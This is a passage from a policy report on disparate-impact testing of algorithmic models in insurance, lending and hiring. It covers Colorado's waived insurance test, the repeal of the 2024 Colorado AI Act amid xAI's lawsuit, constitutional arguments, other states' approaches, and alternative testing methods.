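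1. For approvals, it would run a regression to see whether the groups' approval rates differed by a statistically significant amount. It could control for age, sex, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of cover. A significant gap of five percentage points or more would trigger further testing.
2. For prices, it would run a similar regression on the premium per $1,000 of cover. A significant gap of 5 per cent or more would trigger further testing.
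3. If either gap reached its threshold, the insurer would test its external data variables individually to find which ones contributed.

Suppose an insurer approves 95 per cent of white applicants and 91 per cent of Black applicants, after the controls. The four-point gap is below Colorado's five-point threshold, so the insurer passes the first step. If white customers pay $2.00 per $1,000 of cover and comparable Black customers pay $2.12, the gap is 6 per cent. If that gap is statistically significant, the insurer has to examine its variables. For approvals, this test can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule. Approval rates of 95 and 90 per cent give an adverse impact ratio of 0.95, well above that rule's minimum of 0.8, but they reach Colorado's threshold.

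The permitted controls were the weak point because they did not include an applicant's health, apart from tobacco use. An insurer could therefore exceed a threshold by accurately pricing differences in medical risk between groups. That matters less if the thresholds only decide who has to investigate further. But under the statute, it also matters whether an outcome exceeds its reasonable correlation with losses, and the first two steps do not measure this. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade body, presented its own draft. The Division has adopted neither version.

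### The bulletin that waived the test

Life insurers' first full reports were due in December 2024. The regulation required them to describe tests that followed the Division's requirements, but there were no requirements yet. In October 2024, the Division issued a bulletin excusing insurers from describing the tests. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), issued in October 2025, limited the waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, so later reports would have to describe the tests.

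The Division reissued the bulletin again on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, it now also covers car and health insurers, and the waiver lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a testing rule for that type. Car and health insurers had reports due three weeks after the reissue, and the earlier bulletin had not excused them. All other duties in the regulation still apply.

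The change from a waiver with an end date to one without is a setback for the test but not a reversal. The Division gives a procedural reason, has not called the metric illegitimate, and could end the waiver by finishing the rule. The federal campaign against disparate impact may have made the Division more cautious, but the bulletins contain no evidence of that. The test was already late before the campaign began, and a dispute with insurers over its design could explain much of the delay.

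### New York and the commissioners' association

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on the use of AI and external data in underwriting and pricing. The department tells insurers to check whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, they should ask whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative. These are roughly the three steps of a disparate impact case, except that the insurer works through them itself before anyone complains.

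The letter suggests several metrics, including the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference that lenders use, but sets no thresholds and leaves the choice to the insurer. It is guidance on existing law, so the department could withdraw it much more easily than Colorado could repeal its statute.

Most other states have followed the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators write model rules. Its model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states have adopted in some form, says that existing law applies to decisions made with AI and that insurers should keep a written programme for managing their AI systems. It encourages testing for errors and bias without specifying a metric, and in most states "unfair discrimination" still has its traditional actuarial meaning. The association has since drafted an evaluation tool, a set of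 questionnaires that examiners can use to ask how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, which systems are high-risk and what data they use. The answers could lead an examiner to ask for test results, but the tool does not calculate a disparity.

| Instrument | Legal form | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's governance regulation | Binding, under a statute | None until a testing rule exists | None |
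| Colorado's 2023 draft test | Never adopted | Gaps in approvals and premiums by estimated race | 5 points or 5 per cent |
| New York's circular letter | Guidance | Several suggested | None |
| Commissioners' model bulletin | Guidance, state by state | None | None |

### Whether duties without a metric count as survival

Of the six parts of an evaluation regime, Colorado has kept the norm, which is in the statute, and has assigned the testing to insurers. It has no official metric or threshold, and the data may not exist either, because Colorado does not require insurers to estimate anyone's race. An insurer faces consequences if it neglects its governance, but its duty under the regulation to correct unfair discrimination applies when it detects the discrimination through the Division's tests. Those tests do not exist, so an insurer could file a truthful report every year without comparing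 two groups' premiums.

Colorado's regime has not survived as a way to detect discrimination, because the testing that would detect it never started. It has arguably survived in part, because insurers now have to record which models they use, which version was running when, where the data came from and who is responsible. A regulator will need those records when it eventually adopts a test. Adding a metric to them would be far quicker than starting again, and the statute already gives the Division the authority to do it.

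That argument gets weaker the longer the waiver lasts. Staff who maintain an inventory for a test that never happens may come to treat it as paperwork, as some lenders did with memos for their examiners. The duties are easy to defend politically, since a firm that opposes disparate impact can still want to know what its models are doing. But this kind of governance may last because it never produces a number that people can dispute.

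Colorado's insurers have a rule but no agreed way of measuring, while lenders have established ways of measuring but, for some loans, no federal rule behind them. The lenders' tests are more informative while they last, but a lender can stop them without telling anyone. Colorado's insurers would need the state's permission to stop keeping their records.

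## Can states keep requiring the tests after Washington rejects them?

States can ban unjustified discriminatory effects under their own laws even if the federal government abandons the doctrine. In credit, ECOA preserves state laws that protect applicants more than it does, so the CFPB's 2026 rule removed the effects test from federal regulation but not from any state's law. Whether states will use this freedom is less certain. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to give developers and users of AI broad duties to prevent discrimination, but it repealed them two years later, before they had taken effect or any court had ruled on them.

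### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was separate from the state's insurance law and much broader. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or substantially contributed to decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) quotes the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

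Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. They also had to tell business customers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination or probably had. Businesses that used these systems, which the act called deployers, needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. Each violation could cost $20,000. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

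The act set no metric or threshold. The hypothetical lender with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 would have had to assess the risk and record what it was doing about it, but the act did not determine whether 0.75 was acceptable. The word "unlawful" suggests that this depended on existing discrimination law, which often lets a business justify a disparity.

### From reservations to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 while expressing "reservations". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Polis as objecting that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He also worried that different rules in every state would hold back innovation. Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise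 it.

In May 2025 Polis and Weiser, joined by several members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, asked Colorado legislators to delay the act until January 2027. In August Weiser called the act "really problematic". Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular session or in a special session Polis called, and only moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

President Trump then singled out the act in an executive order of 11 December 2025, which said the act might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid affecting groups differently. A proposal to rewrite the act appeared on 17 March 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser to stop him enforcing the act. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24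 April.

On the day the Justice Department intervened, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the judge to suspend enforcement of the act. According to their motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), Weiser did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it.

A magistrate judge granted a revised version of the request three days later. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts his rules to make that request. The pause also covers any law that replaced the act during the same legislative session.

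The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, with Rodriguez again as a lead sponsor. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

### What the 2026 act removed and what it kept

The new act starts on 1 January 2027, and most of what it removes has to do with finding and preventing discrimination.

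| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Not required |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Documents from developers | Included how they had evaluated the system for discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations, instructions for human review |
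| Notice to consumers | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Correction of data and human review | Required, with exceptions | Kept, with review only where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the problem until 2030 |

The new act covers more technology than the old one. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto point out in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) that a system no longer has to draw inferences to qualify, so a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range could count. But EPIC, a privacy group that supports stronger state laws, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the act exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. For example,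 insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance law on algorithms count as compliant.

The 2024 act would have required the hypothetical lender to look for disparities. The new act requires it to tell rejected applicants what part its model played, and often to give them a chance to have a person reconsider, but it doesn't require the lender to calculate approval rates by race. Human review can catch a mistake in one applicant's file, but federal supervisors learned from the Boston mortgage study that it is a poor substitute for comparing many files.

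Developers also have less reason to test for disparities. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires them to disclose "known risks" and "known limitations", so a developer that tests and finds a disparity may have to disclose it, and can avoid this by not testing.

The norm survives in Colorado's older discrimination laws. The 2026 act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under those laws for automated decisions, and divides liability by relative fault. It also voids contract terms making one company pay for another's discrimination. A business could therefore still want a test to protect itself in a lawsuit, especially where the older law covers unintended effects. The business would also have to keep records for three years, which might help a claimant reconstruct what happened.

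### How much federal pressure mattered

Accounts of the repeal differ in emphasis. Marmor and colleagues say it followed months of legal and political pressure, including President Trump's executive order and the Justice Department's intervention. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) presents it as the outcome of several years of negotiation between supporters of stronger AI regulation and businesses worried about its cost. Vivek's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, mentions several task forces that preceded the vote.

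Colorado had its own doubts about the act before Washington opposed it. Polis objected to liability without intent eight months before President Trump returned to office, and he later supported Republican efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed those efforts. Many technology companies had warned that the act would keep firms out of Colorado.

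But the same objections had circulated through two failed attempts to amend the law. By spring 2026 legislators also faced a presidential order naming the law, a federally backed lawsuit and a 30 June start date. The order could have contributed to the rewrite, since it came three months before the March proposal. The lawsuit came three weeks after the proposal, so it cannot have set off the rewrite.

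The contents of the repeal do not show whether federal pressure caused it, because the parts of the act that it removed were both the ones the lawsuit attacked and the ones that cost businesses the most. Federal pressure probably affected the timing, and perhaps how much the act's supporters were prepared to give up. State officials who already consider a testing duty a mistake have little reason to spend years defending it in court. The same pressure might have achieved much less against a governor and attorney general who wanted to defend the law.

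### The argument that a testing duty compels discrimination

Supporters of disparate impact see a duty to avoid unjustified disparities as a protection against discrimination. In its announcement of the intervention, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's duty violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. The argument has five steps:

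1. A state makes a firm responsible for disparities between groups, including unintended ones.
2. To know whether it is at risk, the firm has to measure outcomes by race.
3. If the firm finds a disparity, its safest course is to adjust the model until the numbers are closer.
4. The firm makes this adjustment because of race. If there are a fixed number of jobs or college places, every gain for one group is a loss for another.
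5. The state could not distribute jobs or places by race itself, so it may not make private firms do so.

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private companies, so the Justice Department's constitutional argument depends on the last step, attributing the firm's choice to the state.

The Justice Department also objected to an exemption in the 2024 act. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems whose only purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department said this authorised deliberate discrimination. Colorado could have answered that objection by deleting the exemption and keeping every testing duty.

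### *Ricci* and later cases

The main argument goes back to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about the firefighter exams that New Haven discarded. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58 per cent) and 6 of 19 Black candidates (32 per cent) passed. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was about 0.54.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. It agreed that the figures were enough to start a disparate impact case against the city. But it found they were not a strong basis in evidence that the city would lose, because the exams might have been job-related and there might have been no equally valid alternative. An employer with a ratio far below four-fifths could therefore break the law by throwing out test results to improve that ratio.

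The Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII, the employment statute, and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to answer it. He reasoned that disparate impact law often requires employers to base decisions on racial outcomes, and that the government may not require private parties to discriminate if it may not discriminate itself. The fifth step of the Justice Department's argument is essentially the same as Scalia's reasoning.

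In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in selecting students at two universities. The majority called admissions zero-sum, because an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. Opponents of disparate impact apply the same reasoning to models. But the universities considered the race of individual applicants, which a race-blind model does not.

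The closest guidance on neutral rules with a racial aim comes from lower courts. A selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for students from every local middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73 to 54 per cent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year, with two justices dissenting, which left the policy in place without deciding whether it was lawful.

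### The replies

States can first reply that measuring outcomes does not classify applicants by race. A lender that estimates race to compare approval rates has not yet approved or refused anyone because of race. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence of discrimination. This is a good defense of a duty to measure, but Colorado's 2024 act also required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, so Colorado would have had to defend what firms did with the results.

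Supporters can also argue that a lender may choose among race-blind models without treating any applicant differently because of race. Suppose the invented lender switches to its fairer alternative model. An applicant from group A who narrowly misses approval gets the same answer as an applicant from group B with the same finances. The lender considered race when it compared the models, but neither model uses race to evaluate applicants.

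*Ricci* makes this reply harder to rely on. New Haven did not mark anyone's exam differently because of race, yet the Court found that it had acted on race when it discarded the results. But the firefighters had already studied for the exam and taken it, and they could see who would have won promotion. The Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender that compares models before using either is in much the same position as an employer designing a test, while a lender that withdraws a model already in use and reverses approvals would be closer to New Haven.

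A third reply is that disparate impact law allows justified disparities. A lender that successfully defends its debt rule can keep its ratio of 0.75, so the law does not require lenders to equalise anything. Barnes & Thornburg report the Justice Department's contrary view that the 2024 act imposed liability based on "statistics alone". That view is hard to reconcile with the act's definition, which covered only "unlawful" differences.

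The Justice Department's better argument is that a firm that could win a lawsuit may still choose to adjust its numbers to avoid the cost of one. The dispute is therefore partly about how firms actually behave. Lenders had faced the effects test for decades, yet some of those that Black and colleagues studied were willing to give up only very little accuracy for a fairer model, which does not suggest that they treated disparate impact law as a quota. Lenders may be unusual, though, because their examiners were used to statistical defences, and nobody can observe how firms would have behaved under a Colorado duty that never took effect.

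The zero-sum step also fits some decisions better than others. An employer with ten vacancies can hire ten people whichever test it uses. A lender may be able to approve more people in total; the alternative model approves 1,090 applicants, compared with 1,050 under the original. Some people in group A still lose out, but far more people in group B gain.

Under current case law, I expect a duty only to measure to survive an equal protection challenge more easily than a duty to reach a set ratio. A duty to search for better models and adopt one if doing so imposes little burden falls between them. Whether it survives probably depends on how far the Supreme Court extends *Ricci* from discarded test results to the design of new tests.

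### xAI's free speech claim

xAI made an equal protection claim too, but most of its case rested on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech or compel it. Its argument begins with how a developer builds a language model. xAI describes the choice of training data, the ranking of good and bad answers and the writing of standing instructions as editorial judgments. It compares them with the choices a social media company makes in arranging posts, which the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

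If building Grok is expression, a duty to prevent disparate impact would require xAI to change what Grok says. xAI argued that it could comply only by altering the training data or retraining the model. It also argued that the act favoured some opinions over others, because a system that disadvantaged a group could be unlawful while one that expanded a pool to increase diversity was exempt. Finally, xAI said users would lose their right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.

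xAI also challenged the disclosure rules, which matter more for testing. The 2024 act required developers to describe how they evaluated and reduced algorithmic discrimination. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses state plain facts about what they sell, such as a food's country of origin. xAI argued that the act's disclosures were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, because researchers disagree about what counts as bias and how to measure it. It suggested that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results.

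This objection applies more broadly than the equal protection argument. Even if a state removed every threshold and every duty to correct a disparity, xAI could still object to having to write the report. Much of that objection would disappear if the state ran the tests itself, but the state would need staff, money and access to the systems. Access is easier to get for a public chatbot than for a lender's private model and its applicants' files.

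Colorado's natural answer is that the act regulated decisions, not speech. The Supreme Court wrote in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. A score that a bank uses to refuse a loan seems further from protected expression than a chatbot's answer to a political question. xAI's claim is therefore strongest for general-purpose chatbots and much weaker for credit and hiring models, which are the focus of most discrimination testing. But xAI's own examples show that the two are hard to separate, since a mortgage broker or recruiter can use the same Grok that answers questions about history.

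Cooper and colleagues note that xAI made similar claims in a suit against a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, and that the trial judge refused to block the law. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in the appeal that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. xAI cites a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court for the western states applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies. Describing training data is less contentious than describing discrimination, so a win for California might not settle whether Colorado's disclosure rules would have survived.

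xAI made two further claims. It argued that the 2024 act regulated business outside Colorado, because it applied whenever a decision affected a Colorado resident, wherever that person was. It also argued that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague. Naming a metric and a threshold would have made the act clearer, but it would also have given the Justice Department a number to call a quota.

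### What the courts have and have not decided

No court has decided whether Colorado's 2024 duties were constitutional. The April order paused enforcement because both sides agreed to it, and the magistrate judge considered convenience and cost, not the merits of the claims. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the pause would last until the court ruled on xAI's forthcoming motion.

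The repeal may prevent a ruling. EPIC expects that some or all of xAI's claims could become moot, leaving no live dispute to decide, because the new act dropped many of the provisions at issue. xAI could still challenge what remains, such as the notices and the documents that developers must provide. If Weiser adopts his rules on the 1 January 2027 deadline, xAI will have until 29 January to ask for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the case could also delay the new act.

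Whether the Constitution permits disparate impact liability is also unsettled. The Supreme Court has never held such liability unconstitutional. In *Inclusive Communities*, it upheld disparate impact liability under the Fair Housing Act but warned that a broader version might raise constitutional problems. A state that requires testing today can therefore rely on existing precedent, but the Court has since become less receptive to race-conscious remedies.

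### Federal moves against state AI laws

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, federal agencies can do so if Congress has given them the power, and courts can strike them down. The Trump administration has tried all three routes.

Congress has been the least cooperative with efforts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In its December 2025 order, the White House asked for legislation to create a single national standard, and it published a framework for that legislation on 20 March 2026. In April, xAI acknowledged that Congress had passed none of the proposals.

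The December order also created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. According to Cooper and colleagues, the department had published no list by late April. The order sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes AI systems alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. That last request is an attempt to use a consumer protection statute against bias rules, on the theory that a model corrected for disparities gives false answers. The theory is weak when a lender chooses between two equally accurate models.

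Litigation has had the clearest effect so far. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Justice Department join an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies is of general public importance, so the department needed no new law to enter xAI's suit. National Law Review (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. The department did not have to win, because the state agreed to pause enforcement within three days and repealed the duties within three weeks.

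The April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability had already directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose it. A state's general discrimination statute could therefore also become a target, even if it doesn't mention algorithms.

### New Jersey and Massachusetts

In December 2025, the same month the Justice Department deleted disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule setting out how disparate impact works under the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers employment, housing, lending and other areas, and it addresses automated hiring tools. Mortgage bankers challenged it in court in September 2026.

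The rule makes firms liable for unjustified disparities, which gives them a reason to test for them even though it does not require testing. It also has a stronger legal basis than Colorado's act did. New Jersey's courts had recognised disparate impact under the state's discrimination law years before the rule, and people can sue under that law. If the mortgage bankers got rid of the rule, claimants could still rely on the statute and the earlier decisions, much as they could rely on the Fair Housing Act without HUD's rule.

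New Jersey may also produce the court ruling that Colorado avoided. The Justice Department's equal protection argument applies to any law that penalises unintended disparities, and New Jersey, which has just adopted such a rule, is more likely to defend it than Colorado, whose governor disliked the state's act from the start. A state victory would encourage other states to adopt similar rules. But if a federal appeals court accepted the department's argument, the ruling would also weaken ordinary discrimination laws throughout the court's region.

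Massachusetts obtained testing without a new rule or statute. In July 2025, less than three months after the federal order against disparate impact, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting models for disparate impact. One model considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

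The settlement required Earnest to pay the money, set up written governance for its models and test them for unfair outcomes. Campbell relied on state consumer protection law as well as fair lending law, so the CFPB's later removal of the effects test left part of the legal basis for such a case in place. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and no judge ruled on whether using the college default rate was unlawful. Other lenders learned that Massachusetts might ask about their tests, but not what results would satisfy it.

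States also have less access to the largest lenders than federal examiners had. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which began with New York's inquiry into possible racial discrimination in mortgage lending, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state law but may not inspect its books as a supervisor would. Routine examinations by supervisors seem to have done more than lawsuits to make lenders test. States have more power over the non-bank companies they license, which include many mortgage and personal lenders.

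### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate adverse impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

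The city's law sets no passing score, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the same model, though a candidate might use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws. Because the employer doesn't have to change its model, the equal protection argument is harder to bring against the city than against Colorado. The free speech objection to compelled reports would still apply.

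The law's practical weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer that concludes its tool does neither publishes nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot see whether an employer uses a covered tool or how much weight it gives the results.

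Enforcement did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer has used.

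New York City's law specifies a metric and who must do the testing, and it requires the results to be published. It remained in force after Colorado repealed its testing duties. But Wright and colleagues found poor compliance even before President Trump's second term, so federal hostility cannot explain it. Employers had little to fear from ignoring the law.

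## Can the same tests be kept under a different legal justification?

A lender or regulator that can no longer rely on disparate impact could keep testing for another reason. The 2026 credit rule kept the ban on disparate treatment and did not change consumer protection law or the banking agencies' guidance on faulty models. Economists also have a test for discrimination that compares how much lenders earn from different groups. All of these could justify collecting much of the same data, but they measure different things, so the invented lender, with its adverse impact ratio of 0.75, gets a different result under almost every one.

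### Testing for proxies

Disparate treatment law still gives lenders a reason to check their models' inputs for proxies, and the need may grow. Venable expects lenders outside housing to experiment more with unusual data and with variables they construct themselves.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the correlation checks Black and colleagues found lenders using can miss a proxy that works only for some values of a variable. For example, a variable that equals 1 for a few Black applicants and 0 for everyone else correlates only weakly with race, but a model can still use it to single out those applicants. In one of Sharma's simulations, a narrow range of a variable's values contained mostly members of one group. The variable's correlation with group membership stayed at about 0.02 however concentrated the group was in that range.

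Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, proposes dividing a variable's values into regions, such as ten equal bands, and finding the region where the group's share is highest. The variable counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B, the strength of evidence the lender requires, is how many times more common the region must be among the group's members than among other people. If B is 19 and the group makes up 20 per cent of applicants, T is about 83 per cent. The formula sets a lower threshold for smaller groups. With a flat threshold of 95 per cent, B would be 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants but about 614 for one that makes up 3 per cent, so proxies for small groups would rarely fail.

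The invented lender passes this test. Its approval gap comes entirely from debts, and 600 of its 900 applicants with high debts, or 67 per cent, belong to group B. High debts are twice as common in group B as in group A. But the threshold would be 75 per cent even if the lender set the parameter B as low as 3, so debt would not count as a proxy. That is the right result under disparate treatment law if the lender uses debt because it predicts default. The 15-point gap in approval rates remains, though, and a lender that tested only for proxies would not calculate it.

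*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes another method, which compares a regression that omits race with one that includes it. If a variable's coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.10 when the analyst adds race, three quarters of its apparent effect came from its connection with race. The Federal Trade Commission used this method in 2007 to study credit scores in car insurance, and Colorado's draft insurance test also relied on it. It is closer to the legal question than Sharma's test because it tests whether a variable predicts the outcome independently of race.

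Neither method can show what a lender intended. Sharma's test also examines one variable at a time, so it can miss variables that reveal race only in combination. The lender chooses B, and Sharma suggests guiding that choice by variables such as credit scores, which practitioners already accept even though they differ between groups. This is practical, but it lets a lender set B at a level its existing variables will pass.

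A lender that finds a proxy usually removes it and loses some accuracy. Sharma proposes adjusting the variable instead, so that it predicts group membership less well. In Californian census data, having no high school diploma was a weak proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race". Removing education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting education instead kept between 51 and 89 per cent of the benefit of including it, depending on the strength of the adjustment.

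The adjustment requires data on race when the lender builds the model, but not when the lender uses it to make decisions. Some lenders' lawyers would probably still object, given the Office of Legal Counsel's argument against racially motivated changes. A lender could answer that its motive was to stop the model from detecting race, which is a much better defence but still untested.

### Unfair practices under consumer protection law

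Federal and state laws ban unfair or deceptive acts or practices, which lawyers shorten to UDAP. Under federal law a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Gillis and colleagues compare these conditions with the three steps of a disparate impact case. Substantial injury takes the place of the initial disparity. The second condition is usually easy to meet, since applicants cannot change their race or see inside a lender's model. Unfairness law has no separate defence of business necessity, so a lender could not win the case just by showing that its model predicts default.

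The two doctrines differ most in how they treat alternative models. Under disparate impact, an alternative normally has to perform about as well as the original, but under a test that weighs injury against benefit, a noticeably less accurate model could be the better choice if it removed enough of the disparity.

Gillis and colleagues tested this difference on three public datasets: incomes from the 1994 US census, German credit records and mortgage applications from the Boston area. They trained 250 to 464 models on each and measured accuracy and the gap in approval rates (or the equivalent prediction) between two groups. For disparate impact, they accepted alternative models up to two points less accurate. For unfairness, they required the gap to shrink by one to four points for every point of accuracy lost.

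Some models qualified only under unfairness law, and others only under disparate impact. Some models of the German data almost closed the gap between men and women but lost about 4.5 points of accuracy, a loss that could be justified under unfairness law but not under disparate impact. One model of the census data lost less than a point of accuracy but narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points. It qualified under lenient versions of disparate impact but under no version of unfairness.

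The hypothetical lender's fairer model, which has the same expected losses as the original, would qualify under both the disparate impact and unfairness standards. Suppose the lender finds another model that loses three points of accuracy but cuts the gap from 15 points to 3. It fails the disparate impact test, which allows a loss of only two points, but passes even the strictest unfairness standard because the gap shrinks by four points for each point of accuracy lost. Consumer protection law could therefore require more of this lender than disparate impact law did.

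No court has adopted these formulas. Gillis and colleagues present them as one reasonable interpretation and say regulators have not explained how large an injury must be or how to weigh it against accuracy. Their simulation leaves out the second condition.

At the federal level, the legal basis for treating discrimination as an unfair practice is already weak. The Federal Trade Commission first used its unfairness power against discrimination in 2022, in a case against the car dealer Passport. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency's statute is not a discrimination law. The CFPB adopted a similar policy that year by changing its examination manual, but a federal court struck down the change in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. The officials who would have to revive the theory have stopped enforcing disparate impact.

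State law is more promising. Every state has a UDAP statute, and state attorneys general can also enforce the federal ban against financial companies. Massachusetts relied partly on its consumer protection law to make the student lender Earnest test its models. The state statutes generally let consumers sue, but a 2018 survey that Gillis and colleagues cite found that seven states exempted most lenders and 21 exempted insurers.

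UDAP law can also reach harms that disparate impact usually misses, such as a lender's chatbot that gives one group more misleading answers about repayment. But if the alleged injury is a racial gap in approvals, the case still depends on the norm the federal government rejected. A regulator could avoid that problem by arguing that a bad model injures everyone it wrongly refuses, whatever their race, but the regulator would then have little reason to compare groups.

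### Checking whether the model is accurate for each group

Bank supervisors have always had a reason to test models that is unrelated to discrimination, which is that a bank loses money when it underestimates defaults. On 17 April 2026, five days before the CFPB published its credit rule, three banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. It recommends "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's predictions with what happened. If the errors persist beyond limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

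The guidance on outcomes analysis does not mention race or sex, but a bank could reasonably apply it group by group. A model is calibrated for a group if the share of people in the group who default matches the share the model predicted.

Suppose the invented lender's model predicted that 5 per cent of approved borrowers in each group would default. Later, 5 per cent of group A's borrowers default, as predicted, but 7 per cent of group B's do, so the model understated group B's risk by two percentage points. Among group B's 450 borrowers, the lender expected about 23 defaults and got about 32. A check of all 1,050 loans together would show a default rate of 5.9 per cent, which is higher than predicted but doesn't show that the whole error is in group B. The difference between 5 and 7 per cent is just under two standard errors, so the lender should look at more loans before it rebuilds the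 model.

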